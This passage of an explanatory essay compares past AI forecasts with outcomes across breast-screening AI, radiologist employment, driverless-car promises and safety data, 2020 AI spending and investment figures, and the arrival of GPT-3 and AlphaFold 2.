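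### Two generations of breast screening

A program that is accurate in a test may still not help doctors, and breast screening provides evidence for and against such programs. The FDA approved the first computer aids for reading mammograms in 1998, after promising trials, and by 2010 radiologists used them on about 74% of American mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms in which clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. Many doctors seem to have taken the absence of a prompt to mean that the breast was healthy.

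Newer programs have done much better. In the Swedish trial MASAI, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read those with the highest score, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the program's marks.

| Result | Two radiologists | With AI |
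|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The last row, published in January 2026, is the most important. A higher detection rate isn't necessarily good, because screening can find slow cancers that would never have harmed anyone. A cancer that appears between screenings is more likely to be one that screening missed. The difference in that row could be due to chance, but the trial was meant to check whether the AI group did worse, and it did not.

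This is strong evidence that AI can save radiologists' time. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the 44% saving came mostly from dropping the second reader. American clinics normally use only one reader, so they can't make the same saving unless they let a program read some mammograms without a radiologist.

### Why hospitals still want radiologists

The predicted replacement hasn't happened. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings, including 1,470 that had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic, which uses AI heavily, increased its radiology staff by 55% between 2016 and 2025, to more than 400.

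Some shortages in the news are of technologists, who operate the scanners, rather than radiologists. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short about 600 technologists.

One reason for the demand is that radiologists do more than read scans. They also advise other doctors, supervise examinations, teach, and in some cases operate on patients using live images. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that work and the other duties grew in step with the number of scans, the same number of scans would need 64% as many radiologists. Scans would have to increase by 56% to keep everyone employed. That much growth is possible, since the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, when digital images replaced film and made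 reading faster.

The 36% figure is old, though, and doesn't apply to every radiologist. Some now work from home and do almost nothing but read scans, so AI could replace a much larger part of their work.

Law and insurance also protect radiologists' jobs. The government health programs Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes on its own, since one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* counters that AI isn't ready to replace them in any meaningful way.

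Only about half of radiologists use any AI, even though assistive tools are legal. That could mean the rules are not the only obstacle. But the rules may also hold back assistive tools, because a hospital that has to pay a doctor to read every scan anyway saves less by buying the software. A change in the payment rules would test Katz's claim better than another accuracy study.

### What would make Hinton right but late

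If Hinton's forecast was only about image analysis, it was partly met by November 2026. AI matches or beats radiologists at finding some common conditions, but Hinton didn't limit the claim to those. Deep learning did not meet a stricter test proposed in a discussion thread, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, that by November 2026 it should be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from any legal requirement for a physician.

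A fair test of Hinton's original claim would use every scan, including the blurry ones, that arrives in a month at several hospitals whose data the developers never saw. Nobody would tell the program what to look for. Researchers would compare its reports with those of radiologists working alone, and use biopsies and later illness to decide which were right. Better results from a radiologist using AI wouldn't count. If the program missed fewer serious conditions and raised no more false alarms, Hinton would have been right about the capability, and the date of the result would show how late it arrived.

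For AI to also replace radiologists, hospitals would have to let programs sign reports, and the number of working radiologists would have to fall while the number of scans held steady or rose.

The advice to stop training radiologists is harder to defend, even if AI passes such a test soon. Radiologists in the United States typically spend five or six years in residency, so those who started in 2016 have already been practicing for several years. If hospitals had taken the advice, they would now be missing about five graduating classes during a shortage. The physician who wrote the *New Republic* article knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

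## Driverless cars, 2015–2026

The progress in neural networks that convinced Hinton about radiology also convinced carmakers that computers would soon drive. In 2015 Toyota bet that it would have cars driving themselves on highways by 2020, according to Fortune's *Flying Cars, Hyperloops and the Other 2020 Tech Predictions* (2019). Three later promises became better known:

- Ford said in 2016 that it would have a self-driving car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021.
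- General Motors (GM) said in 2017 that it would launch driverless taxi fleets in several cities in 2019.
- Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020, and that rides would cost much less than Uber's.

Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Brooks (2020) recalls that he and the investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed to eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of 2020.

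Some carmakers were already scaling back their plans by then. Daimler's chairman had said in 2014 that fully autonomous cars could be ready by 2025. In November 2019 the company announced a "reality check", because making the cars safe had proved harder than it expected and it was now unsure how much they would earn.

虎嗅's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), an analysis of 914 AI companies, found 95 dated promises about driverless cars, more than in any other field of AI. Six had come true, though the analysis also counted promises that aren't due yet. Across all fields, Musk made 78 of the promises, mostly about driverless cars and robots, and kept five on time.

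### The levels of automation

Many arguments about these promises turn on what "self-driving" means. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, warns or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road constantly, ready to take over |
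| 3 | Drives itself under certain conditions | Stays in the driver's seat and takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives itself under certain conditions | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives itself under all conditions | Nothing |

Level 3 cars are very rare and level 5 cars do not exist, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Most driver assistance available to ordinary buyers is level 2, including Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Waymo's taxis are level 4.

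The levels describe who is responsible for the driving and are a poor guide to how well the car drives. A shuttle that circles one parking lot at walking pace can be level 4, while a car that crosses a continent without help is still level 2 if somebody has to watch it. Removing that person is a big step. If a car needs help once every 10,000 miles, its owner might go most of a year without intervening. But a million such cars, each driving 30 miles a day with nobody inside, would need help 3,000 times a day.

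Remote staff also make it harder to define "driverless". In 2019 Waymo ran a small taxi service in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler with nobody at the wheel. Brooks refused to count it as driverless because a person monitored every ride remotely. The service also stopped when it rained.

### How the car drives, and why rare situations set the schedule

Many times a second, a driverless car must perceive what is around it, predict where everything that moves will go, and plan a path and a speed. It usually senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Tesla relies on cameras and uses one large neural network for most of the task, whereas other companies have kept the three steps more separate.

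Prediction is difficult because the car has to act on probabilities. A cyclist coming up behind a parked van will probably swing out around it, so the car should slow down and leave room. A pedestrian standing on the sidewalk will almost certainly stay there. If the car braked for every pedestrian who might step off the curb, it would be too slow to be useful.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The sensors detected her more than five seconds before impact. Federal investigators found that the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the program discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path. The software's designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside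 a crosswalk. The employee in the driver's seat, who was supposed to watch the road, was looking at a phone.

Engineers can fix a fault like that once they know about it, but there are many they don't know about. Suppose a car can't handle ten fairly common situations, which each arise once in 1,000 miles, and 1,000 rare ones, which each arise once in a million miles. It fails about once every 91 miles. Fixing the ten common faults improves that to once every 1,000 miles, which looks like great progress. After that, each fix removes only a thousandth of the remaining failures. A test fleet that drives a million miles will never encounter about 370 of the rare situations.

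Real systems do better than this, because a neural network can often handle situations similar to those it has learned from, and engineers can test variations in simulation. The example still shows why demonstrations misled people. Even before the fixes, the car would complete a ten-mile demonstration drive without a failure about 90% of the time.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

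Fatal crashes are so rare that a company can't easily show that its cars have fewer than human drivers do. In the United States, one happens roughly every 100 million miles. If a driverless car were as dangerous as a human driver, its chance of driving *n* hundred million miles without a fatal crash would be e^−*n*. That is 37% after 100 million miles, 14% after 200 million and 5% after 300 million. A company whose fleet has driven 300 million miles without a fatal crash can therefore say with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of miles needed is about three times the average distance between crashes.

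A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years to cover the required 300 million miles. Even a car twice as safe as a human driver has only a 22% chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash, and a single such crash raises the requirement to about 474 million miles. A major software update arguably restarts the count, since the new program may drive differently.

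Waymo had driven more than 300 million autonomous miles by late October 2026, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). That isn't enough to pass the test. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The Waymo was not at fault, but the crash still counts because the human crash rate also includes drivers who were only hit by someone else.

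Less serious crashes are more common, so researchers can draw conclusions from them sooner. The most careful independent comparison with human drivers is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). Companies had to tell federal regulators about almost any contact, even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers report only around half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them.

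Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles with no one at the wheel, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, excluding freeways. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, alert driver would compare better with Waymo.

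Waymo's own figures are close to those of Teoh and colleagues, who found 81% fewer injury crashes in earlier data. The company says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026), over 271 million miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). These numbers imply about 185 injury crashes, against an expected 1,026. In Los Angeles, the number of Waymo crashes tripled as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell (Enrico, *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, 2026).

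This is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver in the places where they operate. It doesn't apply to other companies, because only Waymo published enough mileage data to calculate a rate.

### Uber, Argo, Cruise and the money

Uber suspended its tests after the Tempe crash and later resumed them on a small scale. In 2020 it gave its self-driving unit to the startup Aurora in exchange for shares, and it also invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

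In October 2022, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the Pittsburgh company they had backed to develop driverless cars, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's managers had decided that a profitable driverless fleet was still a long way off and that the money was better spent on driver assistance, which they could sell immediately.

GM's subsidiary Cruise got further. It began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 and had started in Phoenix and Austin by the end of the year. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, as XCON's rule about disk controllers was for most orders.

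California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report. It never regained the driverless business it had before the accident, and it had lost more than $10 billion by the time GM gave up in December 2024. It's unclear how much longer GM would have kept paying without the accident, since Cruise was already losing a great deal of money. Its managers' lack of candor probably did as much damage as the software.

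Measured in 2025 dollars, funding for driverless-car companies fell 85%, from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023. In the first eleven months of 2026 it reached $18.7 billion, well above the 2021 peak. These figures come from a database by Huxiu (虎嗅) that covers only notable companies.

Investment since 2024 has been much more concentrated than in the first boom. Between 2016 and 2021, 35 companies in the database raised money, and Cruise, the largest recipient, got 23% of the total. From 2024 to 2026, 30 companies raised money, and Waymo got 68%. A single $16 billion round for Waymo in February 2026 accounts for most of that year's recovery. 虎嗅 compares the first boom to an expensive audition that gave later investors a better idea of whom to back. That may be true, but GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and the investors now backing Waymo are different.

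### Waymo at the end of 2026

Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total. By the end of October 2026 it was operating in 15 American cities (Hong, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). It had opened the service to anyone with the app in three of them, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, in mid-October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Bloomberg's estimates add up to more than 3,600 cars, over half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles (reproduced in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026).

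The most detailed figures come from California, where companies must report to a state regulator. Hubbard (2026) calculates in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous peak in April. The cars had stayed off freeways for more than two months before the end of July, which may partly explain the weak summer.

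Between July and September, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger. Remote staff helped stopped cars about 162,000 times, or four times per 100 rides. Brooks expected the cost of this help to determine whether driverless taxis make money. That cost rose with the distance driven, so Waymo also pays people to help empty cars.

Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, doesn't report Waymo's profit or loss separately, but combines it with those of several smaller businesses. Together they had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February, which is about 85 times annual sales at that rate, even if all the revenue were Waymo's. That valuation makes sense only if the service becomes many times larger and each ride earns a profit.

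In October Waymo also borrowed $5 billion, its first loan, so it now has a repayment deadline. It should find refinancing easier than a startup would because Alphabet backs it.

Waymo has been too optimistic about growth before. In 2018 it announced plans for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day, in the early 2020s. In February 2026 it was providing 400,000 trips a week, or about 57,000 a day. That month it also said its new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. It was operating in six metropolitan areas at the time and had added about nine by the end of October.

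### Tesla and the Chinese operators

In January 2025 Musk said Tesla would start a paid robotaxi service in Austin that June without human supervision. The service opened on June 22, but with a Tesla employee in the passenger seat of each car to watch the driving. In July he said the robotaxis would probably be available to half of the US population by the end of the year. At the end of the year they served Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with staff in the cars.

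Tesla first carried passengers without an employee in the car in January 2026. About seven months later, the whole Austin fleet appeared to run that way, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla's total distance without staff in the car rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by September 3.

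By mid-October it was 3.1 million, according to *自动驾驶爱好者，下一批Robotaxi初期会不会配安全员啊？* (马力工坊, 2026), an AI-generated summary of public information. The article lists seven cities in Texas and Florida where Tesla now operates without staff in the car. In the Bay Area the cars still have safety drivers, which the article attributes to local regulation.

Tesla's distance, 3.1 million miles, is about 1% of Waymo's. Human drivers would have about 0.03 fatal crashes over that distance, so we could learn almost nothing yet from an absence of fatal crashes. The pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, points out that robotaxi crashes in recent federal data rose faster than the miles driven, and argues that five interventions by remote operators cast doubt on Tesla's claim to level 4. With so few miles, a handful of crashes can change the rate a lot.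 The argument about interventions depends on what the operators did. If they advised a stopped car, they did what Waymo's staff do thousands of times a week, but if they had to steer to prevent an accident, the car was not driving itself.

China's largest operator is Baidu, whose Apollo Go service gave about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. In 2021 Baidu said it would be in 65 cities by 2025, but in the fall of 2025 it was in 22, including some abroad. Pony.ai, a smaller rival, had more than 1,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025. The Chinese companies publish less about their crashes than Waymo does, so there is no good way to compare their safety with Waymo's.

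### Which promises came true

| Promise | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: drive from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | No such drive by the deadline | Missed |
| GM: driverless taxis in several cities | 2019 | Three cities by the end of 2022; halted in 2023 | Met late |
| Toyota: cars that drive themselves on highways | 2020 | A level 2 system on sale in Japan in 2021 | Too vague to score |
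| Tesla: one million robotaxis | 2020 | A small fleet in 2026 | Not met |
| Ford: self-driving car without wheel or pedals | 2021 | Argo closed in 2022 | Not met |
| Tesla: unsupervised service in Austin | June 2025 | First rides without staff in January 2026 | Met late |
| Baidu: service in 65 cities | 2025 | 22 cities | Not met |
| Tesla: available to half of Americans | 2025 | Two metropolitan areas, with staff in the cars | Not met |

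In 2021, Toyota began selling a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways, as long as they keep watching the road. If Toyota's promise of "autonomous" driving meant level 2, it was a few months late, but if it meant level 4, the promise remains unmet. Daimler said only that autonomous cars "could" be ready by 2025, so its statement doesn't count as a miss.

GM delivered what it had promised, about three years late, and then lost the business. Its forecast was closer than most of the others, but it still lost the money it had invested. This is the reverse of the ten-venture example, in which the investment was good even though the forecasts were poor.

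Other companies have built the kind of car Ford described. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was in service in Austin in 2026, five years after Ford's date. Tesla hopes to start selling it to the public by the end of the year, although buyers wouldn't be able to use it yet (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*).

Most of Musk's million robotaxis were supposed to be cars that customers already owned, converted by a software update. That would have let Tesla expand faster than any company that had to buy its fleet. But according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, Musk told shareholders in December 2026 that the computer chip in roughly four million older Teslas has a hardware fault that severely limits how fast it can move data. Those cars may never work as robotaxis without new computers. By October, Tesla had driven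 3.1 million miles without staff, equivalent to about three miles for each of the million robotaxis.

Some of the skeptics were also wrong. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pickup and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo already offers something very close to that in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Brooks was too pessimistic by at least six years, unless Waymo's use of remote staff disqualifies its service.

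## The 2020 surge: what the $50 billion was and what it bought

Carmakers had promised driverless cars for 2020. The cars didn't arrive, but companies around the world were expected to spend about $50 billion on AI that year. BM.ge, a business news site summarizing a Forbes article, called this a "record investment" on which most companies might not be seeing much return. The figure measures what customers paid for AI products and services, not what investors put into AI companies, which grew at a different rate.

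### Where the figure comes from

The $50 billion figure comes from IDC's August 2020 press release, *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Is Expected to Double in Four Years*. IDC estimated that spending on AI would reach $50.1 billion in 2020 and more than $110 billion in 2024. Even the 2020 number was a forecast, since the year had more than four months left and IDC's pandemic adjustments dated from the end of May.

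Software and services each made up slightly more than a third of the total, and hardware the rest. The largest items were IT services ($14.5 billion), AI applications ($14.1 billion) and servers ($11.2 billion). Retailers and banks were the biggest buyers. Nearly a third of the money went to four uses: automated customer service, sales recommendations, spotting computer security threats, and automating IT departments' work. A typical buyer was paying for a chatbot to answer shoppers rather than a machine that could do any work a person can.

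Two other research firms published much smaller numbers, but they counted only software. Omdia put the AI software market at $16.4 billion, according to AIwire's *After Pause, AI Software Market Expected to Soar* (2020), and The Wire Science quotes $17 billion from Forrester. The software portion of IDC's figure is roughly $17 billion or $18 billion, so the three estimates are close. That may be partly luck, because each firm defines AI software differently.

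### How fast spending grew

Press reports compared the $50.1 billion with $37.5 billion for 2019, an increase of 34%. The 2019 figure comes from a September 2019 IDC forecast, reproduced in BizTechReports' *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Systems Will Be Nearly $98 Billion* (2019).

IDC's 2020 release implies a much smaller increase. IDC forecast average growth of 20.1% a year from 2019 to 2024. Working back from $110 billion in 2024 at that rate gives about $44 billion for 2019, so spending would have grown by about 14% in 2020, to $50 billion. If 2019 spending had been $37.5 billion, reaching $110 billion by 2024 would have required growth of 24% a year.

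IDC must therefore have raised its estimate for 2019 by more than $6 billion between the two editions. In the release, it didn't explain the change, though it had dropped the word "systems" from the name of its spending guide. It had also revised the 2019 figure before, from the forecast in *Worldwide spending on artificial intelligence systems will grow to nearly $35.8 billion* (2019). The difference between two editions' totals thus includes these revisions as well as growth.

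The 14% is the better estimate, and it isn't a surge. The same arithmetic applied to the September 2019 edition gives growth of 34% for 2019, so growth seems to have slowed sharply in 2020. Forrester's *Sizing The AI Software Market* says that growth in AI software also slowed that year because of the pandemic recession.

### What investors put in

Total corporate investment in AI grew about 40%, from $48.9 billion in 2019 to $67.9 billion in 2020, according to Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*.

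| $ billion | 2019 | 2020 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment | 38.7 | 42.2 | 3.6 |
| Acquisitions | 8.5 | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Stock market listings and minority stakes | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Total (before rounding) | 48.9 | 67.9 | 19.0 |

The survey's text describes acquisitions as the majority of the total, but in its own chart they are only 28% of the total, though more than half of the increase. The survey names two deals, Capgemini's purchase of Altran, an engineering consultancy, and the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which made networking equipment for data centers. Nvidia had agreed to pay $6.9 billion for Mellanox in March 2019, so that purchase reflects a decision from the year before the surge. If the AI Index counted the full price, it was more than a third of the value of all AI acquisitions in 2020.

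Private investment rose only 9.3% in 2020, and the number of newly funded companies fell for the third year in a row. The growth came from one category, "Drugs, Cancer, Molecular, Drug Discovery," in which companies raised $13.8 billion, about 4.5 times as much as in 2019. Investment in everything else fell by about 20%, from about $36 billion in 2019 to $28 billion in 2020.

The rest included $4.5 billion for driverless vehicles and $4.1 billion for education. An online tutoring platform in China accounted for much of the growth in education investment. In July 2021 the Chinese government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects, an obstacle unrelated to the technology.

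Stanford has since revised these totals far more than IDC revised its own. Stanford HAI now lists $103.3 billion for 2019 and $221.9 billion for 2020, so investment more than doubled in a year, rather than growing by 40% as the earlier figures showed. The minimum funding a startup needs to be counted has risen from $400,000 to $1.5 million, which should have lowered the private investment figures. The most likely explanation for the higher totals is that the company supplying the data has found more deals or classified more companies as AI companies. Both versions show a surge of investment in 2020, but its size depends on later decisions about which companies to count as AI companies.

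IDC's and Stanford's totals both leave out a good deal, including Google's spending on its own AI researchers. Stanford's covers deals involving privately held companies, and Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) notes that this total excludes companies' internal spending on research and infrastructure.

### What people expected the money to do

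Forrester's 2016 prediction of $1.2 trillion for 2020 measures something different from the $17 billion that the firm later reported for the AI market. The Wire Science compares the two numbers, adding "Oops!", and the comparison makes Forrester's forecast look like the worst one, at 70 times too high.

The $1.2 trillion was the expected revenue of what Forrester called "insights-driven" businesses. According to Forrester's *Insights-Driven Businesses Will Take $1.2 Trillion A Year By 2020*, these were 40 public companies and a large number of startups, with combined revenue of $333 billion in 2015. Forrester's *Insights-Driven Businesses Are Stealing Your Customers* named Amazon, Google, Facebook, Uber and Netflix among them. The total included all their revenue, including sales of books and advertisements. The confusion is understandable because Forrester publicized the number alongside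 its AI predictions. CIO New Zealand reported it in an article about AI in business.

Judged by its wording, the forecast may have been roughly right. The combined revenue of Amazon, Google's parent company, Facebook and Netflix grew by a factor of 3.3, from about $207 billion in 2015 to $680 billion in 2020. Forrester's forecast required the whole group to grow by a factor of 3.6. Nobody can check the other companies without the full list. The forecast was about how fast internet companies would grow, so it has no bearing on whether AI disappointed.

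Investors' hopes for AI software are a better test. *Artificial Intelligence Software Growth Will Fall Below Current Investor Projections*, published by Forrester in December 2020, said that investors expected this market to reach $150 billion to $200 billion by 2025. Forrester expected $37 billion. It thought that software companies would add AI to their existing products but be unable to charge extra for it, because their competitors would do the same. Only 10% of vendors were offering AI versions at a different price, and 60% of buyers expected their current suppliers to provide the AI features. Programs that companies wrote for their own use would produce no sales. On Forrester's account, AI could spread everywhere and improve every product without producing the revenue investors expected.

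The largest forecasts were for the whole world economy. The consultancy PwC expected AI to add $15.7 trillion to it by 2030, and McKinsey expected $13 trillion. Neither forecast is due yet. Both often appeared in discussions of AI in 2020, even skeptical ones such as Tech Brew's *Despite Tech Challenges, AI Is Not Experiencing a "Winter" in 2020* (2020). That article also cited the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which warned that AI companies earned thinner margins than ordinary software companies because they had to pay for cloud computing and for people to help the AI.

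Some of the evidence behind the large numbers was thin. In *AI and Economic Productivity* (2019), written for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, the technology consultant and former professor Jeffrey Funk found that McKinsey had extrapolated many of its estimates from startups' claims. For example, McKinsey predicted a 10% improvement in energy efficiency in Britain and elsewhere based on reported successes at Nest, which makes thermostats, and at Google's sister company DeepMind. DeepMind had reported in 2016 that AI cut the cooling bill at a Google data center by 40%. Three years later, Funk could find no evidence of important gains at other data centers, and DeepMind's talks with Britain's National Grid had broken down. McKinsey had treated the result from one data center, a demonstration in the sense used here, as if it were deployment.

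### How many companies gained

In the spring of 2020 *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed more than 3,000 managers in 29 industries and 112 countries. *Expanding AI's Impact With Organizational Learning* (Ransbotham, Khodabandeh and colleagues) reported that 57% of companies were testing or using AI, up from 46% in 2017, but that only about one in ten was getting "significant" financial benefits.

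To count as significant, the yearly gain in revenue or savings had to pass a threshold that depended on the company's size:

| Company's yearly revenue | Yearly gain required |
|---|---|
| More than $10 billion | More than $100 million |
| $500 million to $10 billion | $20 million |
| $100 million to $500 million | $10 million |
| Less than $100 million | $5 million |

This is a high bar for a small company. A company with $50 million in revenue would need a gain equal to 10% of its revenue, while one with $20 billion would need only 0.5%. A company that spent $200,000 on a chatbot and saved $1 million a year would have made an excellent investment but still counted among the other 90%. Ransbotham and colleagues checked that their conclusions didn't depend on the exact thresholds, but the survey didn't measure return on investment, so the finding that only 10% benefited doesn't show that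 90% wasted their money.

The one-in-ten figure also seems to be a share of all companies, including those that had never tried AI. If all the successful ones were among the 57% testing or using it, they made up about 18% of that group. On the other hand, the managers were judging their own companies, and people who have championed a project are unlikely to underestimate what it earned.

The survey's advice deserves more caution than its headline number. Ransbotham and colleagues estimated that a company just beginning with AI had a 2% chance of significant benefits. Having the right data, staff and strategy raised this to 21%, and building AI into the company's processes raised it to 39%. If people and machines also learned from each other, the chance was 73%. These are correlations from one survey, and a company already making money from AI can more easily afford to reorganize around it.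 BCG also sells advice on this kind of reorganization. BCG's *Annual MIT Sloan Management Review—Boston Consulting Group Study Finds Significant Financial Benefits* (2020) changed the 73% chance to "73% more likely", a much smaller effect.

Large gains are still rare. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, found that 37% credited AI with some effect on their organization's operating profit. About 6% credited it with at least 5% of that profit and called its value significant. This figure can't be compared with the earlier 10% because the definitions differ. Yet 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, so either individuals overestimate the help they get or most of the benefit doesn't show up in operating profit.

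### Funk's forty startups

Funk also examined 40 American AI startups that were valued at more than $1 billion or had raised more than $70 million, and asked whether their products would make the economy more productive.

Seventeen of the 40 startups made basic hardware and software, including seven in cybersecurity. Funk thought the basic tools would take years to lead to anything else, and that better security mostly offsets a rising cost. Eight automated office or other work, but three of those helped companies sell things. If one company wins customers from another with better sales software, the economy gains little. Three startups were in health care, three in transportation and none in housing, the largest category of American consumer spending. Funk concluded that none of the 40 was likely to give the economy a big boost within a decade.

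That decade runs to the end of 2029. Funk admitted that the judgment was subjective, and he had little financial data because almost all the companies were private. He was also asking about productivity, while an investor would ask about returns. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company on the list, was valued at $3.4 billion in Funk's table and at more than $80 billion on the stock market at the end of 2024, so its shareholders did very well regardless of whether security software makes people more productive. Zymergen, which used AI to design microbes for making chemicals, did badly by either standard. It went public in April 2021, admitted that August that it would have almost no product sales that year or the next, and sold itself to a competitor in 2022 for about $300 million, roughly half of what it had raised by the time Funk wrote.

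Funk was most clearly wrong about OpenAI. He listed it at $1 billion and thought that its vague mission, to benefit all of humanity, meant that useful products were many years away. In March 2025 it raised money at a valuation of $300 billion, according to Stanford HAI. An investor who had put the same amount into each of the 40 companies would have nearly doubled the total on paper, even if the other 39 had become worthless and later share issues had cut the investor's portion of OpenAI by three quarters. This applies the ten-venture example to real companies, although few people could have bought shares in OpenAI in 2019.

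### GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

In May 2020, six months after Funk's article, OpenAI published GPT-3, a neural network trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Such a network is called a language model. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as the company's previous model.

Before GPT-3, language programs usually had to be trained on thousands of examples of each new task. GPT-3 could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, it would translate the fourth. It could also answer trivia questions, correct grammar and write short news articles that people could tell from human-written ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But it was unreliable. In OpenAI's tests, when given examples to follow, it added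 two-digit numbers correctly every time but got only about a quarter of four-digit sums right.

XCON could only configure computers, and doctors had to train Watson for Oncology on one cancer at a time. GPT-3 was much less reliable than XCON, but nobody had to write rules for each task it did.

The other result, on November 30, 2020, was in predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years, a contest called CASP gives teams the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The judges score each prediction from 0 to 100, according to how many amino acids are close to their true positions, and consider a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory results. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 had a median score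 of 92.4. In the contests before 2018, the best teams had typically scored around 40 on the hardest proteins.

This was a far better test than most in the history of AI. The task and the scoring were fixed in advance, the teams couldn't look up the answers, and DeepMind wasn't the judge. Still, a structural biologist quoted in The Wire Science called it "laughable" to say that the problem was solved, and said that nobody in the field would care until DeepMind shared its code. DeepMind released the code in July 2021. A year later it had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Two of the program's makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

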